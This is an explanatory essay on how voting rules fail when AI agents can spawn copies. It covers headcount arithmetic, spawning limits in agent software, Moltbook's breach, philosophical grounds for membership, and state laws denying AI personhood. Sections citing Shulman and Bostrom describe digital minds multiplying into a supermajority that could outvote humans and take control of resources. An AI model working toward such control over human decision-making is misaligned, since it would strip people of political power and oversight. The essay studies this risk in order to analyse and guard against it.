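# Representation and voting rules for AI agents that create other agents

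## How agents multiply, and why counting heads fails

Voting rules for AI agents determine how a group of software agents, or the people and organisations behind them, makes a shared decision by counting votes. Parliaments, committees and shareholders' meetings have had such rules for centuries, and most of them rest on the assumption that nobody can create new voters quickly. An AI agent can start another agent in seconds, and the new agent can start more. If every agent has one vote, whoever starts the most agents decides the outcome.

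### Agents, principals and lineages

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and can act on other systems, for instance by running code or sending messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how agents are usually built. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, runs inside software they call the harness. The model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, the model receives the outcome as new input, and the loop repeats. A model that answers one question and stops has no loop, so it is not an agent on their definition.

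An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A spawned agent is one that another agent started, either as a copy of its creator or as a different system. The first agent (the root) and all its descendants make up a lineage.

Spawning is a routine feature of commercial software. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its tool for programmers, describes how one agent hands work to others, called subagents. The main agent has a short description of each available subagent and starts one when part of its task matches the description. The subagent has its own instructions, tools and working memory, and returns a summary when it finishes. By default it runs on the same model as its parent, though the user can choose a cheaper one. A variant called a fork inherits the parent's prompt and tools, which makes it close to being a copy. Requests from either kind count towards the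 same usage limits as the main conversation, so the bill can still be traced to one principal even when several agents have done the work.

### Where agents vote today

Agents already vote, mostly on small things. In task decisions, several agents answer the same question and the software keeps the most common answer. Some online organisations governed by recorded votes let members delegate their voting to software, usually with votes in proportion to the tokens a member owns. Researchers run simulations in which language models act as voters. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, accounts vote on one another's posts.

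No country gives an AI agent a vote in public elections, so everything written about such elections is hypothetical, as are proposals to give agents a smaller role. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies ways for the public to steer AI, imagines an agent representing each citizen. If legislators were considering a bill to phase out petrol cars, the agent would forecast how it would affect that citizen's finances and air quality, and legislators would learn on what conditions people would accept it. The project also expects the first teams of agents to borrow familiar human arrangements, such as "single-vote democracy". It thinks these will suit agents poorly because voting systems save human attention, which agents do not lack in the same way. The ease of copying a voter seems a more serious problem.

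Copying agents is most harmful when agents with different principals vote together. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from "federated" ones, in which several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In a federated system, an organisation that copies its agents takes voting power from the other members. Within a single organisation, extra copies may distort an answer, but nobody loses power to them.

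### The five-firm case

Suppose five firms share a system and each brings one agent. The franchise, the rule on who may vote, gives every agent one vote, no matter who made it. This is headcount voting, and it looks fair at the start because each firm has a fifth of the votes.

The fifth firm's agent now spawns three agents, and each of those spawns three more. The lineage has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 members. The other firms still have four agents between them, so the fifth firm has 13 of 17 votes, or 76%. It has broken no rule, and the other firms have lost no votes.

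The firm needs fewer than thirteen agents to control a simple majority vote. After the first round of spawning, its four agents tie with the other firms' four. A fifth agent gives it five of the nine votes, so the other firms cannot outvote it even if they all agree.

The general arithmetic is short. If every agent spawns *b* others, generation *d* has *b* to the power *d* agents, counting the root as generation 0. The whole lineage up to that point has

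1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

members. With *b* = 3 and four rival agents that never multiply, the count runs as follows.

| Generation | New agents | Fifth firm's agents | All agents | Fifth firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 76% |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 44 | 91% |
| 4 | 81 | 121 | 125 | 97% |
| 5 | 243 | 364 | 368 | 99% |

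The other firms would respond by spawning agents too. If all five spawn at the same rate from the same moment, each ends with 13 of the 65 agents and is back at 20%, having paid for thirteen agents to get the influence it once had with one. No firm can safely stop first, because its share would shrink as the others kept spawning.

Nor does catching up help much if the others start late. Say the four rivals copy just as fast but one generation behind. The fifth firm's share then settles near 3/7, or 43%, more than double its fair fifth. With a lead of two generations it settles near 9/13, or 69%, and the firm keeps its majority for as long as everyone goes on copying at the same pace. A stiffer majority requirement only raises the price: at nine tenths the fifth firm needs 36 agents, and its third generation brings it to 40. (That no rule which ignores who controls the agents can do better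 takes a separate proof.)

All of this assumes that the thirteen agents vote alike. If they judged each question independently, the firm would not control all thirteen votes. But the firm or its agents write the instructions and choose the model and tools, and by default the offspring run on the parent's model. A firm that wants a bloc can tell its agents how to vote. The agents could still disagree with one another, but the other firms would be unwise to count on it.

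The fifth firm has in effect bought votes. Every extra agent uses computing power, though an agent that exists only to vote uses very little. Counting each agent as one vote therefore weights votes by spending on computation, even if the people who adopted the rule didn't intend that.

### How many agents one party can run

The numbers in the five-firm case are tiny by present standards. Until June 2026 a subagent in Claude Code could not start subagents of its own. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, an unofficial guide, dates the change to 9 June and gives the new limit as five levels. Anthropic enforces its depth limit by taking the tool for starting agents away from any subagent that has reached the bottom level. (A fork at that level still sees the tool listed, but gets an error when it tries to use it.)

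OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, also limits breadth. According to a September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, agents can by default delegate down to depth five. Each may have five active children, which the user can change to any number from one to twenty, and a session may have eight child runs at once. Five children per agent at each of five levels would come to 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. Including the root, one user would have 3,906 agents and could outvote 3,905 other users with one agent each.

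That figure is a ceiling calculated from the settings, and the user's budget would probably run out well before the agents reached it. In another way the figure is too low, because the limit applies only to children active at one time. An agent whose children have finished can start new ones, so several successive groups might take part in a vote that stayed open for a day. The principal can also start a second root. Headcount voting treats thirteen agents in one family tree the same as thirteen that the firm launched separately, so capping the tree's depth does not limit the firm's total.

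Large organisations run far more agents than any single user. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research its Claude models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time during August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as over 30,000. Anthropic said that its monitoring had analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month.

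The figure of 30,000 counts working agents regardless of who or what started them, so it is evidence of the population's size but provides little information about lineages. One company also governs them all, and no vote is involved. But if a company brought that many agents into a headcount vote, it could outvote 29,999 organisations with one agent each.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is the one well-documented case of a platform where agents vote and nobody limited how many agents a person could have. It describes itself as a front page for the "agent internet". Agents also post, comment and earn a reputation score called karma. In early 2026 Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents and drew much excited commentary.

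*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, describes how the firm's researchers found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. With the key they could read and change the whole production database. The number of agents in the database matched the public claim, but there were only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. The researchers also found no limit on the rate of registration, so anyone could have signed up millions of agents with a simple loop. The site didn't check that an "agent" was an AI either, so a human could post as one by sending an ordinary web request.

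Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) reported within days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* interpreted the same numbers as a sign of heavy centralisation behind the headline count. Wiz was milder in its advice to developers, and attributed the missing safeguards to how new this kind of platform is.

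Wiz's finding shows that accounts can outnumber owners by nearly a hundred to one when registration is free. It is much weaker evidence about agents that create agents, because Wiz counted accounts per owner, and an owner with a script can open 88 accounts without any agent creating another. The average also doesn't show how accounts are distributed among owners. The ratio could be the same on a site where everyone has 88 agents and on a site where one person has a million, but on the second site that person would hold a permanent majority. The number of owners is uncertain too, since several email addresses or social-media handles may belong to the same person.

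Moltbook's votes had another weakness, unrelated to copying. Outsiders could change the database, so Wiz warned that posts, votes and karma scores from the period of exposure were in doubt. Someone who wanted to win a vote might not have needed a fleet of agents, since altering the records would have been quicker. A rule about who may vote does little good if outsiders can edit the result. Moltbook's maintainers fixed the security holes within hours of Wiz's first message, but that did not settle how many votes an owner should have.

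### The right to copy and the right to vote

Legal scholars anticipated this difficulty well before there were agents to count. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, named it the "Copy or Vote Paradox". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, starts with a scenario from the legal scholar James Boyle, in which a machine announces that it is self-aware and nobody can refute it. Boyle had asked whether people could then shut the machine down. In Calo's extension, the machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the Supreme Court case that counts procreation among the basic civil rights, and claims a right to reproduce in the only way it knows, by copying itself. Its copies ask to count towards representation in Congress and later ask for the vote.

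Either demand would cause trouble by itself. Seats in the House of Representatives follow population, so copies could shift power between states before any of them voted. Calo thinks that granting such rights to beings that can copy themselves without end would overwhelm the system of government. One right must be given up, and he leaves open which: "the fundamental right to copy, or the democratic right to participate".

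Calo doubted that machines would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He used the paradox to show how much trouble conscious machines would bring, then turned to the robots of his own day. Two years later, in remarks that The Boston Globe (2017) reported, he said that the American constitution rests on biological assumptions and asked what would become of them if an AI could make ten million versions of itself every second. At that rate, the AI and its copies would outnumber a country of 300 million people in half a minute.

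The problem has arisen earlier than Calo expected because it doesn't require a machine with a claim to rights, as his version does. In the five-firm case, it arises because the rules count the fifth firm's agents, even if those agents aren't conscious and don't want anything.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must "either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". The argument depends largely on the minds being reliable, because a maker who can predict how they will vote effectively controls their votes. A large new population of independent voters would also change politics, as immigration or a baby boom can, but without giving anyone that control.

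Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions as tentative, and this one is in tension with another, that two beings alike in function and experience should not differ in moral status merely because they came into existence in different ways. They respond by separating moral status from treatment. Copies that came from illegal mass-replication might have the same moral status as other minds and still face limits on their political power, because the limits would remove the motive for making them. This practical suggestion does not depend on what digital minds may be owed, since a person who gains no power from extra copies has no political reason to make them.

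Of the two options, regulating creation already exists in software in rudimentary form, since Claude Code and OpenClaw both have limits on depth and number. These limits are poor protection for a vote. OpenClaw's users can change its limits within a range, and because the code is open, a determined user can rewrite the range as well. The person who controls the limit is then the one who gains by raising it. To protect the other four firms, someone outside the fifth firm would have to enforce the cap, with the power to inspect its machines and count what runs on them. Bostrom and Shulman accept this consequence for a world of digital minds and would have society monitor even privately owned computers. Firms that merely share a platform are unlikely to give one another that kind of access, so it is more practical to start by changing the vote itself.

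## Whether humans, agents or both should be represented

Any change to the vote has to start with deciding who is a member. Political theorists call the question of who should have a say in which decisions the boundary problem. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) collects eleven working papers on it from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Most are about people, such as exiles, the elderly and citizens of other countries, but one, by Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, is about AI systems.

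A group cannot settle its own membership simply by voting, because it must first know who may vote. Robert Goodin's chapter in Bowman's collection quotes the theorist Frederick Whelan, who admitted that the decisions defining a democratic community are "inescapably undemocratic". Suppose the five firms vote on whether spawned agents count. If each firm still has one agent, the proposal probably fails by four to one. If the fifth firm spawns first and all its agents vote, the proposal passes by thirteen to four. The firms therefore need a reason other than the vote count for admitting agents or keeping them out.

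### Four grounds for membership

The broadest basis for representation is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he worried about a friend in Latin America who had said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Goodin has argued that the principle includes everyone everywhere in every decision, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg noted that the principle requires only that a member have an interest that the decision affects, and that nothing in it limits interests to humans.

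Spawned agents have interests in a thin sense. The philosopher John Basl holds that existing AI systems, like organisms that feel nothing, are organised towards goals, and that things can go well or badly for them relative to those goals. He calls these "teleo interests". If teleo interests are enough for a vote, all seventeen agents in the five-firm case are members and the fifth firm has 76% of the votes. But viruses have teleo interests too and would also be members, which is a good reason to think that such interests are not enough.

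Giving votes to spawned agents also risks counting one interest many times. Suppose the five firms vote on how to share computing time, and the fifth firm has started agents to finish a report. The firm and its agents share the goal of finishing the report. The firm already has a vote because of that interest, so if the agents vote too, the same interest counts again for each of them.

A subagent that runs for ten minutes has nothing at stake in a rule that takes effect next month. Carefully applied, the all-affected principle would therefore exclude most spawned agents from most lasting decisions, even if their interests mattered a great deal while they ran. It would also give firms a reason to keep their agents running until the vote was over.

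The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which those bound by a decision should share in making it. Its supporters disagree about what it means to be bound. On a purely legal view, a rule binds whoever has a legal duty to obey it. Only a legal person can have legal duties, so an agent would need legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and be sued. Some theorists think only beings with the right capacities can have that status. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg reply that legislatures have not applied this limit, since infants have legal rights although they cannot bring a case, and rivers in India and New Zealand have legal personality. On this view, an agent's claim to membership depends on the law of the place where it runs and hardly at all on its own characteristics.

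The firms on a shared platform are parties to a contract, which is the nearest thing to law there. If one of the fifth firm's agents misuses data, the other firms will complain to the fifth firm, which can pay a penalty or lose its access. All thirteen of its agents act under the one set of duties the firm accepted. That is an argument for giving the firm one vote.

Other supporters of the principle follow the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that every legal system claims legitimate authority. It can claim this only over beings able to accept it as legitimate. A driver who stops at a red light is obeying someone, but a driver who stops because a tree has fallen across the road is not. Much of what keeps an agent within the rules works like the tree, because the software around the model blocks the action. Other rules reach the model as written instructions, which it interprets and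 usually follows, and these are more like the red light. But an observer can't tell from compliance alone whether the model accepts an instruction as legitimate or merely produces the behaviour its training favoured.

Moral status is a different kind of ground for representation. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, so that cruelty to it wrongs the being itself as well as its owner. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg use moral status to repair the all-affected principle, counting only interests that deserve political concern. How much this excludes depends on the standard used. Ben Saunders, a political theorist, would include all sentient beings. Rainer Bauböck also requires a sense of self and a capacity for purposive action. Today's agents appear to act purposively, but nobody knows whether any of them is sentient. Moral status also doesn't limit how many agents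 would qualify. If the fifth firm's root agent has it, twelve others of the same make presumably have it too.

The remaining ground for representation is the ability to take part. Democracies exclude small children because they cannot yet weigh a public question, although nobody doubts that children matter. Agents may be able to take part without mattering morally. A language model can read a proposal, argue both sides and cast a vote within seconds, possibly without experiencing anything. The philosopher Christian List, whom Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg cite, argues that a system above some threshold of autonomy is a new centre of agency, distinct from its designers and owners, however it came into existence. His argument would cover an agent made by another agent.

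An argument based on autonomy would not cover a copy that votes as instructed, since the copy has no autonomy on that question. The fifth firm's agents may have a claim to vote if they decide for themselves, but then the firm cannot count on their votes, and dictating those votes would remove the claim. The firm could get around this by making agents that reason freely from values it has chosen, and predicting what they will conclude.

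Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle rules out AI systems as members, but that both principles are incomplete. They argue that a member must also be the kind of being whose interests matter and who can act politically, and they think it is uncertain whether AI systems will ever meet both conditions. If they are right, the fifth firm's agents currently have no claim to thirteen votes, but this doesn't settle how to treat agents that do meet both conditions.

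### Seats for people only

The simplest position is that only people and their organisations have seats. An agent may cast its principal's vote, as a proxy does at a shareholders' meeting, but a principal with thirteen agents still has one vote. In the five-firm case, the fifth firm goes back to 20% of the vote.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute defend this position in *The Rights Monster* (2026). They hold that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground them. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they consider it unlikely in current neural networks because of how those networks are built. They add that even if present systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like way in which companies now run them makes the problem worse. The five-firm case illustrates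 this, because a right needs a holder that persists, and a firm may start twelve agents in the morning and have none left by noon.

Accountability is the more practical argument. The other firms can hold the fifth firm to its promises because, unlike a subagent, it has assets and a reputation and will exist next year. If a subagent votes for something reckless, its principal or the other members will bear the consequences. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of AI systems and oppose giving those systems even the limited legal personality that companies have.

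The position is harder to defend on the grounds that we may simply prefer our own kind. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers the view that communities may favour their own members over strangers, as most states do when they spend more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. But a digital mind that works as somebody's assistant or adviser may be closer to the community's daily life than a person on the other side of the world. Loyalty to one's community might then be a reason to include the assistant and exclude the foreigner.

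One of the position's two weak points is that principals do not represent their agents neutrally. If agents could suffer, and the five firms were voting on whether to stop running them in a way that made them suffer, every firm would gain from keeping the agents cheap and none would be accountable to them.

The other weakness is that "people only" doesn't specify which people. One firm may have ten employees and another ten thousand, so giving each firm one vote is already a choice about how to represent people. The fifth firm could also register twelve subsidiaries, give each an agent and ask for thirteen votes on behalf of thirteen principals. That takes longer and costs more than starting twelve agents, but it produces the same 76% of the votes. It would be easier still if AI systems ran the companies.

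### Agents as members in their own right

The best argument for representing agents rests on two principles that Bostrom and Shulman put forward for consideration. Both principles go back to a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They hold that two beings have equal moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under substrate non-discrimination, this is true even if the beings are made of different materials, such as neurons and silicon. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, it is true even if they came into existence differently, for instance by birth and by copying.

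Neither principle covers an agent that works very differently from a human brain, and Shulman and Bostrom warn against applying them carelessly to anything other than an exact duplicate of a human mind. They note that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. The principles therefore do not show that any present agent is equal to a person.

Within a lineage, however, the conditions are easy to meet. Two copies of one model with the same prompt function in the same way, and if they have experiences, those are probably alike. If the five firms admit root agents because of their moral status, then under the ontogeny principle they cannot treat a copy's status as lower merely because it is a copy. If moral status alone earns a vote, the fifth firm's lineage has thirteen of seventeen votes, the same as under headcount voting.

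Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds became an enormous supermajority of the population, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including over welfare payments and the system of property rights. They illustrate the stakes with a basic income. If a government divides a fixed sum equally among all its members and digital minds keep multiplying, each share eventually falls below what a human needs to live on, though it may still be enough to run a digital mind. If the government instead spends the money where it buys the most life, it may have to choose between a year for a digital mind and a day for a human. Humans could be outvoted on either policy even if no one in the majority wished them harm.

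Neither author accepts that outcome, and some of their ways of avoiding it are exceptions to the principles themselves. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that a being's relationships can raise its moral status, as a baby's or a pet's do. Shelly Kagan holds that it can matter what a being might easily have been. A severely disabled human, for example, came from a process that nearly always produces people with ordinary capacities. Either account could give humans a higher status than some machines with similar minds, but neither would give one copy of a machine a higher status than another, since copies have much the same relationships and origins.

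The other exception is that Bostrom and Shulman would limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, whatever their moral status. This does not cover the fifth firm's agents, because the firm broke no rule when its agent spawned twelve others. For the exception to apply, the firms would first have to prohibit mass-replication, which means agreeing on a limit and finding out who has exceeded it. The exception also penalizes the copies for what their maker did, much as laws once denied inheritance to children whose parents had not married. If the copies have moral status, this needs more justification than deterring their maker.

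A better way to justify the rule is to ask whether we would accept the same rule for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely limit how fast anyone could reproduce, perhaps with permits or a bond to cover the children's needs. If people could copy themselves exactly, constitutions would change to stop whoever could afford the most copies from winning elections. For example, a person and their copies might have to share one vote. If a rule would be fair to humans who could copy themselves, applying it to agents that can is not discrimination. This argument covers legal copies as well as illegal ones, so it is much more useful to the other four firms.

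Bostrom and Shulman offer a further reason for treating related copies as a unit. The law holds people responsible for what they did years ago, even if they have changed in many ways since. Several instances of one AI may resemble one another more closely than a person resembles their younger self, so the instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. Members of a lineage with a collective right to vote could still have individual moral status.

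### Interests without votes

The third position is to represent humans and agents by different means. A group can take a being's interests into account without giving it a vote, a distinction that the argument over membership tends to blur. Children, for example, have strong legal protection but cannot vote. Similarly, in November 2024 the voters of Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights that did not include a vote.

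Simply adding the two kinds of member together would achieve little. The table compares some arrangements in the five-firm case.

| Who votes | Votes in all | Votes the fifth firm controls | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| Every firm | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Firms and agents together | 22 | 14 | 64% |
| Firms, plus one guardian for all agents | 6 | 1 | 17% |

With firms and agents in one pool, the fifth firm still has a comfortable majority, and it can restore the old 76% by spawning more. The last row assumes an independent guardian whose single vote stays the same however many agents there are. (A sixth vote makes ties possible, so the firms would need a rule for breaking them.)

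A guardian acts for a being that cannot act for itself or cannot wisely be allowed to. Similarly, a trustee controls property but must use it for somebody else's benefit. In Bowman's collection, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius applies the idea to people who do not exist yet. Under the all-affected principle, they should have representation because present decisions affect them, and he imagines "guardian angels" who would vote in their interests.

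Arrhenius's main finding is a warning that, with guardian angels, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Roughly, if votes are proportional to what each person stands to gain, the policy with the largest total gain wins, and a policy that creates more happy people creates more votes for itself. Because the number of unborn people has no obvious limit, they could outvote the living every time.

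The same would happen if each agent had its own guardian. The fifth firm's lineage would have thirteen guardians to the other firms' four. The firm could no longer dictate the votes, which is an improvement. But its agents' guardians would vote for what was good for the agents, and the firm could design agents that benefit from more computing time. Honest guardians would then vote to give the fifth firm more of it. A guardian for agents in general, with a fixed voting weight, would avoid this, as would a separate chamber.

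A guardian does not need a vote. The United Kingdom has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. A platform could have a similar adviser on agents, and the firms would have to hear its advice before they decided. Because the adviser would have no vote, nobody could multiply its voting power by copying agents, but the firms could ignore its advice. A guardian with a veto over a short list of matters, such as how agents are run, would be harder to ignore. If the firms choose either kind of guardian, they will probably choose someone who does not cost them much.

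The group can also limit what agents vote on. The political theorist David Miller, in another chapter of Bowman's collection, distinguishes who may take part, whom the decisions bind, and which decisions the body makes. Five firms might let all seventeen agents vote on which of two software fixes is more likely to work, where a wrong choice wastes an hour, but decide for themselves how to divide the costs. The fifth firm would still dominate the vote on fixes, but it would have less reason to seek that control.

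Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise of this kind, although theirs concerns resources more than votes. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that are very efficient at turning resources into well-being, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find the split almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary humans would find it perhaps 90% as good as keeping everything, because a civilisation of digital minds would be so rich that even a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be vast.

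Shulman and Bostrom find it hard to make the bargain last, because once humans are a tiny minority, the majority can vote to cancel their share at any time. They suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to keep the arrangement. Humans would then be safe because they had chosen in advance what the voters would want, as the fifth firm does.

### Past exclusions and manufactured consent

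One objection to excluding agents is that similar arguments have been used to exclude people. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discrimination between humans and digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and urge anyone who wants to defend a human privilege to study the record of similar positions first. Goodin's chapter in Bowman's collection gives a less extreme example. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the Poor Man's Guardian, a radical newspaper, predicted that middle-class men who won the vote would help workers win it too. Once the middle-class men had the vote, they preferred to leave things as they were. Each new voter dilutes the votes of existing voters, which gives them a motive to find reasons against admitting more, and humans now have that motive to exclude agents.

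The reasons may be good or bad whatever the motive behind them. One difference is that workers, women and colonial subjects already existed, with lives and interests of their own, and no faction had created them to win a vote. Admitting them gave power to people who had lacked it, but the fifth firm would gain more power if its twelve spawned agents were admitted.

Defenders of past exclusions also argued that servants would vote as their masters wished and wives as their husbands did, so giving them the vote would only give masters and husbands more votes. The secret ballot was a good answer for people, because a master cannot punish a servant for a vote he cannot see, and the servant has opinions of his own. Secrecy does not help with agents, because the firm chose their opinions before the vote began.

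Engineered preferences matter more than the material an agent is made of, because a vote is evidence that an arrangement is acceptable to the voter only if the voter would have answered differently had it been unacceptable. Suppose an ordinary member supports 80% of the arrangements that are good for her and 20% of those that are bad for her. Her support is four times as likely when an arrangement is good for her, so it is fairly strong evidence. An agent whose maker has ensured that it always votes yes is equally likely to support an arrangement that is good or bad for it, so the ratio is one and its vote provides no information. Thirteen such votes provide none either, because multiplying their ratios still gives one.

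Bostrom and Shulman similarly think informed consent cannot reliably protect an AI, however intelligent, if its maker engineered the consent. They also worry that a single, unusually compliant mind could copy itself to meet demand, creating a huge underclass whose members have all agreed to their own exploitation. For the same reason, they advise against making minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds would endorse their own creation.

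Shulman and Bostrom don't always object to designing an agent's motives. They compare it with genetically engineering a child to respect its parents, which many people would find wrong even if it did no harm. But they note that a child has a natural course of development that the parents could leave alone, while a programmer has to choose some objective. An engineered child might also have buried wishes that conflict with the engineered ones, whereas a designer might be able to build a digital mind without such conflicts. These are decent reasons for thinking that a designer can permissibly give an agent certain values, but they don't make the agent's later agreement evidence that the designer chose well.

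The argument has limits. Upbringing also shapes human preferences, sometimes thoroughly, and people don't lose their vote because of it. The 80% and 20% above are a matter of degree, and some agents may prove less predictable than some people. The argument also weakens one case for excluding agents. If a company trains its agents to say that they do not want a vote, their saying so is no evidence that they are content without one. An agent whose consent is worthless may still have interests, and because its preferences were engineered, someone other than its maker should look after those interests, which is the case for a guardian.

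### Law and opinion in 2026

Several American states have adopted the humans-only position in law, at least as far as AI is concerned. Idaho was the first, in July 2022. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, the same statute denies personhood to nonhuman animals, elements of the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, with a list that includes land, weather, plants and atmospheric gases. The article reads the legislative history in Idaho and Utah as resting on a belief that personhood for anything other than *Homo sapiens* dilutes human rights. Tammy Nichols, then a representative in Idaho, did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". (Companies are legal persons too, so a strict rule of *Homo sapiens* only would abolish more than its supporters intend.)

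Tennessee joined them in 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the measure passed the House by 93 votes to 2 and became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The word "person" in the state's code now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to AI's spread into roles that only humans used to fill in the Tennessee House Republicans' announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

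Other states have proposed such laws but not yet enacted them. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, counted at least nine states that had enacted or introduced them. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March, but the bill had stalled in the Senate by June, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri when Rost wrote. Kentucky Democrat Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for the 2027 session. She told LEX 18, in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, that she wanted to protect Kentuckians and have the law recognise that AI is not a person.

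Ohio's bill goes furthest in listing what an AI system may not do. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), a summary for the state's legislators, the bill would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, the bill's sponsor answered "imago dei", meaning that humans are made in God's image.

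Rost objects that the laws are permanent. None of those he examined expires, requires a scientific review or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. He proposes either that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a review be compulsory if a body such as the National Academies reports a material change in the science. Either proposal would suit someone who thinks that present agents have no claim to membership but is unsure about future ones. The Nonhuman Rights Project has also challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

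There is less evidence on opinion. The Regulatory Review essay cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. That phrase could cover anything from a faint sensation to a mind like ours. A researcher could also think experience likely and still oppose rights for AI, or support protecting AI from cruelty but oppose giving it a vote. The survey therefore doesn't show how many experts would admit agents as members.

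The lopsided votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee suggest that denying AI personhood is uncontroversial among politicians of both parties, but they are weaker evidence of the politicians' reasons. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on AI, and the aim in Kentucky is to stop criminals from blaming AI. A legislator could support either bill for those reasons without having an opinion on whether AI systems can have interests. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven kinds of things that cannot be persons, and Rost found that most of the states had not debated AI consciousness as a separate question.

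These laws change little for the five firms. A statutory definition of "person" governs how courts read the state's other statutes, and it would not obviously prevent private companies from agreeing to count one vote for every agent on a platform they share. The firms' own rules are enough to make the thirteen votes of the fifth firm's agents count, even if those agents are not legal persons.

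## Why a rule that ignores control cannot stop replication

The least intrusive change would let every agent keep its ballot and alter only how the ballots decide the outcome. Such a rule is control-blind, meaning that it does not use information about who controls which agent, so nobody would have to trace agents to their owners or inspect the fifth firm's machines. The other four firms also want the rule to be replication-proof, meaning that creating more agents never increases the creator's share of the vote. A short proof shows that if a control-blind rule must also treat both options alike and give nobody a reason to abstain, it can be replication-proof only if the number of votes does not affect the outcome.

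Computer scientists and economists studied this problem before agents could create other agents, because anyone with several email accounts could already vote several times online. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) surveys this work and calls a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by taking part under more than one identity. Majority voting is not false-name-proof. If one voter prefers A and two prefer B, the supporter of A can add two identities and win by three to two. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide is not false-name-proof either. In the five-firm case, the chance that the drawn ballot belongs to the fifth firm would rise from 1 in 5 to 13 in 17.

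People who use false names usually hide it, whereas the fifth firm creates its agents openly. This openness makes no difference under a rule that ignores control, because nobody considers who controls each agent when counting votes.

### The proof for two options

Suppose the firms are choosing between A and B. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the chance that A wins with *a* votes for A and *b* votes for B. Under majority voting, this is 1 if *a* is larger, 0 if *b* is larger and ½ if they tie. Because *p* can take any value from 0 to 1, the proof covers rules that use a lottery as well as rules that don't.

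Voting should never hurt the voter, or agents would have a reason to stay away. One more vote for A therefore cannot lower A's chance:

*p*(*a* + 1, *b*) ≥ *p*(*a*, *b*)

Extra identities should never help. Once A has at least one vote, whoever cast it could start another agent to vote the same way, so one more vote for A cannot raise A's chance either:

*p*(*a* + 1, *b*) ≤ *p*(*a*, *b*), if *a* is at least 1

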